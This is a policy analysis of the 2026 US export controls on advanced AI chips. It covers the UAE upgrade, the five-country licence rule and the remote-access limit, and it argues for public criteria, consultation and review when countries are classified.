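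The two Emirati companies can keep their status by becoming "U.S. companies" before the deadline; otherwise, they will have to apply again. The rule doesn't define "U.S. companies", as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out. BIS also intends to look favourably on licence applications that involve MGX, an Emirati AI investment company.

Any other company in the UAE can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS must tell the company the result within five more days. This procedure is better than the one most countries have for questioning their own classification. But its standard is loose, because officials consider American security and foreign policy interests as well as the company's compliance record.

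Critics doubted that the United States had received enough in return. Just Security argued that the UAE appeared to have made no new security commitments, and that BIS had removed the licence conditions limiting Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres. An August 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee cited reports that Commerce Department staff had warned that chips could reach China from the UAE.

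There was also a possible conflict of interest. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected in the committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026) that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The purchase does not prove that money influenced the UAE's upgrade. A published standard would have made the suspicion easier to test, because outsiders could have checked whether the UAE met it.

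The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, however, describes the new status as formal recognition that the country is one of America's most trusted technology partners. Morgan Lewis expects the arrangement to be a template for other Gulf and strategic partners. If so, those countries will probably each negotiate similar terms separately, as the UAE did.

### Five countries move down

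On 16 November 2026 BIS released the five-country rule, shortly before a planned meeting between President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping. From 19 November exporters needed licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Previously, exports to these countries had needed a licence only if the buyer was a company based in China or another D:5 country.

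BIS described its test for choosing the five countries as a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in the rule's summary and as an "unacceptable" risk in the background section. The first wording compares a country with others, so someone with good enough data could in principle check it. The second depends on how much risk the United States will accept, which could change without any change in the country.

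The Secretary of Commerce may add to the list of five countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Adding one Emirati company to the approved list requires consulting both. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, described the rule as giving the secretary "wide discretion". BIS's summary includes the power to add countries but no procedure for removing any of the five.

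| | UAE, July 2026 | Five countries, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Military partnership, trade and investment, and good export controls | Risk of diversion |
| Buyers who need no licence | The government, G42 and Core42 for now, and eight American companies | Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, if the exporter files reports |
| Public comments | None invited | Open until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect |

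The exemption for American companies is practical because American investigators and courts can easily reach a company based in the United States, so BIS can punish it if chips go missing. But the exemption treats equally careful buyers differently based on nationality. A German or Singaporean bank, for example, needs a licence that an American bank does not need to equip a data centre in Singapore. American cloud companies also gain an advantage over their local competitors, whose chips may arrive later or not at all.

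BIS threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties. It also said it might put foreign companies on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. BIS did not explain in the summary what counts as tolerating evasion. A government could fail to stop smuggling because it was complicit, because it lacked trained customs officers, or because the smugglers were good at hiding. It would matter a great deal to Indonesia which of these BIS would punish.

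The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after BIS stopped enforcing it. The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement and the control on AI model weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster noted, so it still has the jurisdiction to add another country later.

### A limit that applies everywhere

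A separate part of the November rule treats countries more equally. It covers data centres that rent computing power to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. Wherever the data centre is, a licence is required for chips going into it if those customers will get more than 12 million TPP in total. In H100s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760

The limit would be only about 260 next-generation processors, at about 46,000 TPP each. Data centres count as one if they are networked to work together. BIS will review licence applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users.

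Before this, American export law largely did not cover renting out chips. BIS said in a 2009 opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore lawfully rent the same chip in Malaysia.

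Data centres that already exceed the limit must get a licence within 90 days of the rule's start, which is 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster called BIS's claims about the legal status of some earlier arrangements "contestable". An operator may have relied on the old opinion when signing its contracts.

The remote-access limit also addresses part of Just Security's criticism of the UAE upgrade. It applies to Emirati data centres too, and BIS had said in July that its list of approved buyers did not override such controls. G42 therefore needs no licence to buy chips for its own use, but it needs one if it will rent more than about 760 H100s' worth of them to Chinese companies.

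This limit is a much clearer standard than the diversion test. A company can count its machines, and a government can see that the same number applies in Malaysia and Germany. But the limit does not address the physical diversion of chips to China, the danger BIS cited when it named the five countries.

### The public evidence of diversion

BIS described all five countries the same way in its summary and did not name them in its press release. Public information about diversion through them is uneven.

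Singapore and Malaysia have the clearest connection to a known case. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained controlled Nvidia chips. Its law minister said the servers had gone on to Malaysia and investigators did not yet know whether that was their final destination. In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people with illegally sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Both cases are evidence that traders saw the region as a possible route. The Singapore charges also show that the country's police were willing to pursue the problem, which should count in its favour.

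Trade figures are easy to misread. In its financial year to January 2025, Nvidia recorded 18 percent of its revenue from customers billed in Singapore, and some observers took this as a sign of smuggling. Nvidia said it had shipped less than 2 percent there, and that the gap arose because international companies use Singapore to handle their invoices. By Nvidia's account, an outsider who relied on the billing figure to judge diversion would have overestimated the chips reaching Singapore about ninefold.

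In the best-known Indonesian example, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that a Shanghai company was going to rent the use of about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. This was legal under the American controls but went against their purpose. It is a good reason for the remote-access limit, but it is not a case of diversion.

It is harder to explain why the rule covers Brazil. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) links the rule to a loophole that Chinese companies used in Southeast Asia. TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, announced a large data centre in north-eastern Brazil in 2025. But ByteDance already needed a licence to obtain advanced chips anywhere, so that project alone would not require a rule for all Brazilian buyers. BIS may have relevant intelligence that it cannot publish.

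Epoch AI's smuggling estimate makes the overall danger credible, but it does not show that Brazil was a riskier destination for chips than India, Mexico or the UAE. To show that, BIS would need to compare the share of each country's chips that went missing, or a similar measure. A raw count would make any large data-centre market look dangerous, including Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

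The quality of a country's controls doesn't obviously separate the two groups either. BIS credited the UAE with effective export controls and the presence of an American export control officer. Malaysia has required a permit since July 2025 for anyone exporting or transhipping high-performance American AI chips, and BIS has long kept an officer in Singapore. Singapore was already in A:6, one of the favoured groups. Perhaps the Emirati system works better in practice, but BIS did not publish an assessment comparing the countries.

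Formal defence ties do not predict the decisions any better. The United States had named both Thailand and Brazil Major Non-NATO Allies, a status that brings some privileges in defence trade. The UAE had a more specific advantage because it had supported a recent American military campaign, promised large investments and negotiated directly over AI. These are understandable reasons to favour a partner, but they mean that the United States weighed the risk of diversion against other interests for the UAE, while it told the five countries only about the risk.

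### How Singapore and Malaysia responded

Singapore responded within a day. A government spokesperson called the country "a trusted international business hub, underpinned by a strong rule of law", according to Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026). The spokesperson added that Singapore did not condone companies using their connection with it to get around other countries' laws. Its digital and trade ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), and the government was discussing the measure with American officials.

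Singapore answered carefully, defending its reputation without accusing the United States of treating it unfairly. It has a lot of business with American companies to protect, and many of those companies can still receive chips under the exemption.

Malaysia said on 18 November, one day before the rule took effect, that data centres in the country must comply with the American rules. Analysts told CNA that closer scrutiny of where AI chips go could slow the industry's growth. Malaysia's support for compliance gives BIS some evidence that pressure works, but it may also reflect how little choice the country had. Its data centres would lose access to more chips if they ignored the rule, and the government had just received a warning about tolerating evasion.

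Southeast Asian governments had anticipated a problem of this kind. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war*, an opinion article, described two dilemmas for the region: whether to build its technology around one of the great powers, and how to prevent the illegal diversion of restricted chips. Preventing diversion is partly a matter of policing, which a government can improve, but whether to align with a great power is a political choice. If a government cannot see how BIS measures diversion, it will struggle to know whether better policing would be enough or whether the United States also wants it to take sides.

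### The case for speed and discretion

The American government has some good reasons not to consult first. If BIS had announced in September that Malaysia would need licences from November, smugglers would have had two months to stockpile chips. The danger is greater for chips than for most goods, since chips that reach China can be used to train models for years. BIS used its exemption from giving advance notice and taking prior comments for both the UAE upgrade and the January rule on China.

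Technology also changes faster than regulations. The 2009 opinion on remote computing predates the current market for renting AI chips. In its November release, BIS argued that rapid advances in cloud computing had made it increasingly possible to use advanced American hardware from abroad. A fixed international standard written in 2009 would probably have missed this. But BIS left its own opinion in place until 2026, even though it had the power to act quickly.

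Discretion lets officials act on intelligence without revealing an informant, and respond when a smuggling route moves to a country that was not a problem before. A precise threshold would also help evaders. If BIS published the number of missing chips that would put a country on the list, a smuggling network could spread its purchases over several countries to stay below it. Nvidia had lawfully done much the same when it designed the A800 to fall below the limits in US export controls.

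Discretion also helps the United States bargain. It obtained investment and security promises from the United Arab Emirates partly because it could offer something valuable in return. The threat of a downgrade gives other states a reason to monitor their own companies, which American inspectors could not do alone.

These arguments are strongest in the few weeks around the introduction of a new restriction. They are much weaker for the UAE upgrade, because buyers had no reason to stockpile before BIS loosened a control. BIS might have to hide how it learned about a particular company, but it could tell Thailand whether its problem was weak customs inspections, missing laws or poor cooperation with American investigators.

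The American record since May 2025 also shows that discretion has drawbacks for the government that keeps it. BIS dropped one worldwide scheme, the Commerce Department circulated and withdrew another, and BIS then had to explain which part of the first it was still enforcing. A foreign government asked to spend money on stricter controls could reasonably wonder whether the standard would change before it finished.

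## What multilateral rules would require, and the objections

Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad, published the short essay *Rationed Intelligence* on Völkerrechtsblog in June 2026. BIS had dropped the three tiers a year earlier, and five months after the essay appeared the agency singled out Malaysia and four other countries. The essay gives most of its legal claims only a sentence or two, but it makes the case for rules on classification more directly than longer policy papers from the same period.

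### The argument and its legal basis

Kumar's reasoning has five steps:

1. The United States alone sorts other countries, and it can do so worldwide because advanced chips depend on American technology.
2. The sorted countries have no international forum, no right to an explanation and no appeal.
3. This undermines sovereign equality, the principle in Article 2(1) of the UN Charter that all member states have the same legal standing.
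4. It also undermines the right to development, which the UN General Assembly declared in 1986. If one government's security preferences decide who gets the chips that a modern economy needs, that government can cancel the right in practice.
5. Security concerns are legitimate, but power over such an important technology should be subject to shared rules. At a minimum, these must include public criteria, participation and review.

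The first step is broadly right, although since May 2025 the United States has decided on a few countries at a time rather than enforcing worldwide tiers. Kumar adds that Congress wants more control. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for two years and require congressional approval for individual AI chip licences. The second step is slightly too strong, because a country can complain to the WTO, even if the United States can block the ruling.

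Sovereign equality helps the argument less than Kumar suggests. It gives Luxembourg the same legal personality as China, but it does not oblige a government to trade with all others on the same terms. In 1986, after the United States had imposed a trade embargo on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that a state need not keep trading with another for longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or other specific legal duty requires it. The court still ruled against the embargo, because it breached a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. Malaysia's nearest equivalent to that treaty is GATT, which has a security exception.

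The principle counts more strongly against the American rules where they apply inside other countries. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule requires licences for transfers within the five countries as well as shipments to them. A Malaysian company in Kuala Lumpur needs the US government's permission to sell its used H100s to another in Penang.

Governments have objected to this kind of jurisdiction before. In June 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The European Communities protested that this violated international law. A Dutch court ordered one American-owned company to deliver its goods despite the ban, finding that the United States had no jurisdiction over the sale. President Reagan lifted the controls that November. Malaysia could argue more strongly from this precedent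 than from Article 2(1), because the dispute was about who may regulate a company, not who must sell to whom.

The right to development has a weaker legal basis. The General Assembly adopted the declaration on it by 146 votes to 1, with 8 abstentions and only the United States against. Such declarations do not bind governments. They can help create customary law if states then behave as though they had a legal duty, but this would be hard to show for a duty to supply technology. The United States joined the consensus on the 1993 Vienna Declaration, which reaffirmed the right, but that text is not binding either. Africa's human rights charter makes the right binding on African governments. In 2023 the UN Human Rights Council sent the General Assembly a draft treaty on the right, which would bind only the states that joined it.

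The declaration also gives the right to "every human person and all peoples", whereas Kumar is mainly concerned with the standing of states. Article 3 supports Malaysia best because it calls on states to cooperate in removing obstacles to development, but it does not specify whether a licence requirement is such an obstacle, or how to weigh development against security. Kumar also tries to derive the right from sovereign equality, arguing that equal states may choose their own economic policies. But that freedom does not imply a right to another country's exports.

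Neither principle therefore obliges the United States to meet the three demands. Kumar nearly concedes this by calling the legal limits on a state's right to control its exports "modest", and Kumar's conclusion is about what the law should be. Only the argument about dependence is sound. A government that can shut others out of a technology they can't get elsewhere owes them an explanation and a chance to answer. A reader can accept this without relying on the 1986 declaration or thinking that the controls are bad policy.

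### Others who want shared rules, and some who don't

Some researchers make similar demands for practical reasons. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) focuses more on AI models than on chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, although the company partly restored it within weeks.

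Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent countries to negotiate for "published criteria for restriction, advance consultation, allied carve-outs and remedies", much as governments secure supplies of energy and weapons. They also argue that publishing criteria is in supplier states' own interest, because unexplained restrictions push customers towards rival suppliers. Their list covers most of what Kumar wants, but the carve-outs for allies conflict with it. An assurance that Britain negotiated for itself would not help Indonesia, and could push it further back in the queue for chips.

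Two papers from 2025 describe international bodies that would decide who can buy chips, but mainly to limit dangerous AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an agreement whose members would share a list of restricted countries. Exports to those countries would in effect need a licence from an international authority. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a multilateral body would set the thresholds for chips and devise a system for classifying buyers and deciding how many chips they could receive. National agencies would issue the licences.

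Moving the decision to an international body would not by itself make it fairer. Under the proposal in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, the quantities would reflect "safety, geopolitical, and developmental considerations", and "geopolitical" could cover almost everything Kumar objects to. The paper suggests the G7, the OECD or the UN as the host, and of these Malaysia belongs only to the UN.

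Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement takes the opposite approach to Kumar's, offering excluded countries a way in but no part in designing it.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint. If this is right, a country's classification will matter less each year, and governments could spend years negotiating rules for a form of control that is weakening. But classification may still restrict law-abiding buyers, such as a Singaporean bank, long after it stops restricting smugglers, because those buyers won't use the grey market.

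### Criteria that a government could meet

BIS listed the five countries because of the risk of diversion, so a public test should measure that. It could use four indicators. The numbers here are only examples:

| Indicator | Standard for passing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Export law | The country requires permits to re-export or tranship advanced AI chips | Officials may not enforce the law |
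| Inspections | Its government allows 90 percent of requested checks on buyers within 30 days | The supplier state could make too many requests |
| Follow-up | Its police or customs service opens a case within 60 days of a credible report | A case can stay open and go nowhere |
| Missing chips | Inspectors fail to find fewer than 2 percent of the chips in a random sample | Inspectors need to know where each chip should be |

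BIS already has a public rule much like the one for inspections. In October 2022 it announced that if a foreign government prevented it from checking a company for 60 days, it would put the company on a list of buyers it could not verify. After another 60 days, it would start the process of adding the company to the Entity List. The penalty falls on the company, but the government can see what it has to do to prevent it.

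It is fairer to judge countries by the rate of missing chips than by the count. Suppose that 2,000 of one country's 200,000 chips have disappeared, and 500 of another country's 10,000. The first country has lost four times as many, but its rate is 1 percent and the second's is 5 percent, so a chip sent to the second is more likely to go missing. The United States could reasonably care about the total as well, since 2,000 chips are more useful to China than 500. The test could limit both the rate and the total, provided that it stated both limits.

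Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If they picked 300 at random and found them all, they could be about 95 percent confident that no more than 1 percent of the country's chips were missing. In practice they would need a larger sample, because chips often sit eight to a server and tend to disappear together.

Knowing where to look is harder. Export controls assume that someone can check how buyers use chips after a sale and detect diversion through third countries, but as Ansari points out, the controls don't provide the means to do either. Belfield suggests giving each advanced chip a unique identity and recording its transfers and owners from manufacture to destruction. Until such a registry exists, a test could use the other three indicators, but it would measure a government's efforts better than their results.

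American officials could object that published criteria show smugglers what to avoid. A smuggler can't easily change whether Malaysia has a permit law or lets inspectors in, but the missing-chip rate is easier to manipulate. A network could take a few chips from each of ten countries and keep every country's rate below 2 percent. But it would need front companies in all ten and would have to get past ten customs services, which is expensive and gives investigators more chances to catch it. Inspectors could also keep their choice of sites secret, just as tax offices publish the tax rules but not the names of the people they plan to audit.

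Secret intelligence is a more serious problem. An informant might reveal that a minister's brother runs a smuggling ring in a country that passes all four tests. The criteria would therefore need an emergency ground for listing a country on secret evidence, and officials who dislike explaining their decisions would be tempted to use it every time. To limit this, the listing could expire after 120 days unless an independent panel had seen the evidence and upheld it. The supplier state could also publish how many of its listings relied on this ground, so that others could see whether it was using the published criteria at all.

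Kumar also wants the criteria to be "principled" but doesn't define the word. If it means that the criteria must relate to the danger they are supposed to prevent, the four indicators qualify. Some of the reasons BIS gave in the Federal Register for upgrading the UAE do not, because neither trade nor help in a war indicates how many chips go missing. If it only means that a government must be honest about its reasons, the United States could meet that standard by publishing a scale that awarded points for investment and military cooperation. Such a scale would be poorly suited to preventing smuggling, but it would at least let Saudi Arabia find out what an upgrade required.

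### Participation without a veto

The least demanding form of participation is notice, in which the supplier state would tell a government that it planned to list the country and give it a month to reply. Buyers could use that month to stockpile chips, so the supplier state would list the country provisionally and impose the licence requirement on the first day. The provisional listing would lapse if the supplier state missed its deadline for answering the country's reply. BIS's interim final rules also take effect before BIS has considered comments, but they stay in force even if it never answers them.

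Some American controls leave time for consultation. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule extending its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, and in November it suspended the rule for a year. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. Since BIS can suspend a security rule for fourteen months, it can probably spend thirty days hearing from Malaysia while a provisional restriction is in force.

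Consultation would go further and cover the criteria themselves. For example, every two years the supplier states would send draft criteria to all affected governments, meet them, and publish answers to their main objections before adopting the criteria. Kumar dismisses the 2025 comment period because foreign governments could not meaningfully contest the basic premises of the classification. In a meeting before drafting, India could have argued against giving every middle-tier country the same quota regardless of population. BIS might have rejected the argument, but it would have had to explain why.

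One objection to giving affected states a vote is that America's rivals could block the rules. On 17 November 2026 China's commerce ministry accused the United States of having "abused export controls" and threatened countermeasures, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. China would presumably vote against any criterion that kept it on the restricted list. Russia's behaviour in the Wassenaar Arrangement shows how much one hostile member can obstruct when every decision needs consensus.

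International bodies can make decisions without consensus, though. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a fund that helps developing countries comply. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on the fund's executive committee. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group.

If adopting a chip criterion required a majority of five supplier states and a majority of 100 affected states, China and Russia could not block it by themselves, but 50 affected states voting together could. Three suppliers and a majority of affected states could also adopt a criterion that the United States opposed. The United States might object to that more than to China's vote. China could claim a seat in either group, because it buys American chips but also makes its own and controls exports of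 other technologies.

The affected states would not all want the same criteria. Singapore would probably support a demanding test of customs enforcement, because it could expect to pass. Indonesia might not, because it has thousands of islands to police. The UAE has already negotiated a better status for itself and might prefer no general test. A vote could therefore produce criteria that suited the better-organised affected states and did little for the others.

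People who worry about rivals also overlook the influence those rivals already have. The United States suspended its affiliates rule in November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on rare-earth exports. China had no vote on the American rule, but it could bargain with rare earths that the United States needed. Governments with less to bargain with would gain more from a formal procedure. Consultation with published answers would give them one without giving anybody a veto. This would probably satisfy Kumar, who wants affected states "present at the table" but does not ask for a vote.

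### Review with deadlines and secret evidence

A country can't contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it, so review has to begin with the listing itself. A procedure might run as follows:

1. **Day 0.** The supplier state lists the country provisionally and gives its government written reasons, with a public summary and a confidential annex.
2. **Day 30.** The listed country replies.
3. **Day 60.** The supplier state answers the reply and confirms, changes or withdraws the listing.
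4. **Day 120.** A panel of three decides whether the evidence and the published criteria support the listing.
5. **After the ruling.** If the panel finds that they do not, the listing lapses unless the supplier state's head of government renews it in writing and gives public reasons.

The last step resembles the UN Ombudsperson's procedure, in which a recommendation to remove a name takes effect unless governments override it. This step is weaker than a binding ruling because an American president could renew every listing. But the president would have to do so openly, after independent reviewers had found the evidence inadequate.

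The duty to give reasons should fall on the whole government, not just BIS, which may not have all the evidence for a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed.

Some courts already handle secret evidence in security cases. Since 1998 Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission has heard appeals by people whom the government wants to deport or exclude on national security grounds. A lawyer with security clearance, called a special advocate, sees the secret material and argues on the person's behalf, but generally can't discuss the material with them. Special advocates have complained that this makes some allegations almost impossible to answer, since only the accused may know the innocent explanation. The procedure still tests the evidence better than leaving it with the officials who made the accusation.

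The United States has a more limited precedent. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, to sell its wind farm projects near a navy training site in Oregon. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence behind the order and respond to it. Countries lack the constitutional right the company relied on, but the case shows that officials can separate secret evidence from the rest, even when a president acts on national security grounds.

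Choosing the panel would be difficult because the United States would not show intelligence about smuggling in Malaysia to a Chinese judge, and would be reluctant to show it to a Malaysian one. The members could be retired judges with security clearance from countries that already share secrets with the United States. Malaysia might not trust a panel of Americans, Australians and Canadians, so it could be allowed to choose one of the three members from the list of cleared judges, as well as its own special advocate.

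Chips also move much faster than legal cases. A smuggler may be able to replace a front company within days, and regulators are already behind if Chatham House is right that the grey market is growing faster than they are. A four-month case would be useless if the United States had to wait for the result before acting, but under this procedure it would not have to, because the licence requirement would stay in force throughout.

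Delay would mainly hurt the listed country. By Epoch AI's estimate, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months in 2026. If that continued, quarterly sales would grow by these factors while a country waited:

- Four months: 2^(4/9) ≈ 1.4
- Four years: 2^(48/9) ≈ 40

South Korea waited about four years to get back on Japan's white list. A country that waited that long for chips could win its case and still be far behind its competitors, so deadlines are as important to it as the panel's independence.

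Smugglers change routes quickly, which is another reason to let old listings expire. If they stop using Thailand a few months after exports there start to require licences, a listing based on last year's traffic will mostly restrict honest buyers. The rules could require the supplier state to renew each listing every year with new evidence. Officials could fairly object that smugglers would return as soon as the restriction ended, so the renewal test should consider whether the country's controls had improved as well as how many chips had recently disappeared.

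### A hypothetical case: Malaysia

Malaysia's experience in November 2026 shows what such a procedure might change. BIS released its rule on 16 November. Two days later, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, was still seeking official details from the US Embassy and American trade representatives, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). He wanted to know how the licences would work and what the rule meant for data centres that serve third parties. The Malaysian government planned to inform all 117 approved data centre projects once the US government officially communicated the requirements.

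Johari also told data centre operators to comply, AsiaOne reported, so they had to follow rules that their own government was still trying to clarify. On 19 November, the day the licence requirement took effect, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported that companies needed clearer guidance and more support.

Now suppose that the four indicators and the review procedure had already existed. **Everything in the following timeline is invented, except Malaysia's permit law.**

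- **16 November.** BIS imposes the licence requirement provisionally and notifies Malaysia. The notice explains that Malaysia passes on its export law, which has required permits since July 2025, and on inspections and follow-up. It fails on missing chips, because inspectors looked for 600 chips and could not find 30 of them, or 5 percent. The confidential annex names the data centres.
- **16 December.** Malaysia replies that its investigators have found 21 of the 30. The owners had moved them to other buildings without updating the registry. Nine are still missing, and 9 ÷ 600 = 1.5 percent, which is below the limit of 2 percent.
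- **15 January.** BIS accepts the correction but keeps Malaysia on the list. It argues that the sample was small and that the true rate for the whole country could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.8 percent. It also has secret evidence that a customs officer helped smugglers.
- **16 March.** The panel rules for Malaysia. The published test set a limit for the sample, and Malaysia was under it. If BIS had wanted more certainty, it could have checked more chips or written a stricter test. The special advocate shows that the secret evidence came from one informant and concerned an officer whom Malaysia had already dismissed. The listing lapses unless the President renews it.

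If the secret evidence had shown, from several sources, that senior officials were still protecting the smugglers, the panel could have ruled the other way and Malaysia would have stayed on the list. Malaysia could still have received a short summary of a problem at a particular port, which is more specific than "higher-than-normal risk".

| | What Malaysia received | What it would have received |
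|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement | From 19 November | From 16 November, provisionally |
| Reasons | In the rule's summary, one phrase for all five countries | Its result on each of four tests, with details in confidence |
| Chance to answer | Diplomatic talks, and public comments until 19 January | A reply in December, which BIS had to answer by 15 January |
| Independent decision | None, because BIS does not hear appeals against its regulations | A panel ruling by 16 March |

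Under the hypothetical procedure, Malaysian buyers would still have needed licences, and the requirement would have begun three days earlier. The main benefit would have been to give the Malaysian government something specific to do. Malaysiakini reported that Malaysia was investigating alleged re-exports of chips. In the real system, the government can describe its findings in a public comment or give them to a diplomat, but there is no published standard for those findings to meet.

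Brazil might benefit more than Malaysia, since the public evidence of diversion in Brazil is weaker and BIS would have to produce better evidence. The procedure would be least useful if diversion were not the real reason for the listing. If the United States mainly wanted leverage in trade talks, the President could renew the restriction even after Malaysia had passed every test and won before the panel.

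### Whether better criteria would still favour the strong

Kumar raises an objection to the whole proposal, which is that public criteria "would themselves constitute a new sorting system" and technologically advanced states would still have the most influence over what counted as principled. In the Malaysian example, someone has to choose the limit of 2 percent, and if a close American ally had a rate of 2.5 percent, the United States might prefer a limit of 3 percent. Singapore can also afford a chip registry and a well-trained customs service more easily than a poorer country can.

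Kumar answers that imperfect reforms have helped before. The main example is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom and, in Kumar's view, distributed participation more broadly and let affected countries see the basis for controls. The example is weaker than it looks, because Wassenaar's members no longer decided together who could buy the goods. The published lists show which goods the members control, but not why a member refuses to sell them to a particular country, which is what Kumar wants to know about chips.

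Kumar concludes from this history that some form of shared governance that includes affected states "is better than none". This is too general, because a shared standard could leave a poor country worse off than American discretion does, for instance by requiring a registry the country couldn't afford. The country would also find it harder to win sympathy for its complaint, because the United States could point out that dozens of governments had approved the standard.

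A better answer to the objection is that a weak state can use a published rule against the government that wrote it. In the hypothetical case, BIS chose the limit of 2 percent, and Malaysia won because BIS could not change the limit after seeing the result. Malaysia needed a clear criterion and someone independent to apply it, but not equal influence over the drafting. Public criteria and review would therefore probably do more for most affected states than the say in making the rules that Kumar emphasises.

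The objection remains strong against criteria that powerful states choose with particular countries in mind. Kumar mentions "reciprocal obligations" as one of the standards proposed in the existing literature but leaves them out of the three minimum demands. Such obligations could help, because supplier states would have to meet the same criteria as everyone else. The United States has its own problem with diversion. In November 2025, its prosecutors charged four people who had allegedly exported chips from American soil, so the American missing-chip rate would be useful to know too. A government that expected to publish its own rate would think harder about what limit was reasonable.

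Reciprocity would not guarantee equal treatment, since FATF did not list the United States despite its failing grade on company ownership. But FATF published the grade, so other governments could cite it when they complained of a double standard.

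## Who could run such rules, and why states might refuse

A procedure like the one imagined for Malaysia needs an institution to hold the consultations, send the inspectors and keep a list of judges who may see secret evidence. As of late 2026, no international body does this for AI chips, though several could be adapted or created to do it.

| Body | Members | How it decides | Authority over chip access |
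|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization (WTO) | 166 | By consensus, with voting as a fallback | Its rules cover export restrictions but include a security exception |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42, including Russia | By consensus | Members agree which goods to control, and each chooses its own customers |
| New agency modelled on the IAEA | None yet | Unsettled | Would depend on its treaty |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all 193 UN members | It discusses, and its co-chairs publish a summary | None |
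| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | It writes assessments | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 founding members | A council decides | None over export licences, though it aims to widen access to AI |
| Pax Silica | 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan | By voluntary agreement | None that binds, though members promise to try to give "trusted partners" access |

### The WTO and Wassenaar

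The WTO has the best legal starting point because its treaties already bind the United States and nearly every affected state, but those treaties are hard to change. The South Centre, a think tank run by developing countries, explains the procedure in *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026). A decision has consensus if no member present formally objects. Members may vote when consensus fails, but they almost never do.

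A few dozen governments could write an agreement on classifying countries that would bind only the governments that signed it. Adding it to the WTO's rulebook would still require consensus among all WTO members, including those that had not signed. In 2024, India and South Africa used this requirement to keep an investment agreement out of the rulebook, though more than 120 members supported it. Every member would have to accept any relaxation of the requirement, as the South Centre points out, so any government that benefits from the veto can protect it.

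The signatories could instead make their agreement outside the WTO and appoint their own panel. They would lose the WTO's power to authorise retaliation, but this matters less while the Appellate Body cannot hear appeals.

Wassenaar's members, by contrast, know how to run export controls, but most affected states are outside it, and Russia can block any change. According to CSIS, members usually get one chance a year to add an item to the lists, and a new entry can take up to three years even when nobody obstructs it. Like-minded members have therefore begun informally coordinating controls on unlisted items, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one".

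A formal successor without Russia could move faster, but several governments would have to pass new laws before it could classify countries. CSIS found that no American ally controls advanced chip exports to the whole of China, with the partial exception of Taiwan. The EU can't impose such controls because that power belongs to its member states. Malaysia and Brazil would still have no seat.

### An agency on the nuclear model

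Belfield's chip agreement would pair an agency with the main supplier states. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also draws on the IAEA, along with the chemical weapons inspectorate and Wassenaar, but it aims to let governments halt the training of dangerous AI systems. It does not assume that the political will exists. No government has started negotiating to create either agency. The IAEA opened in 1957, almost four years after Eisenhower proposed it, with American backing throughout.

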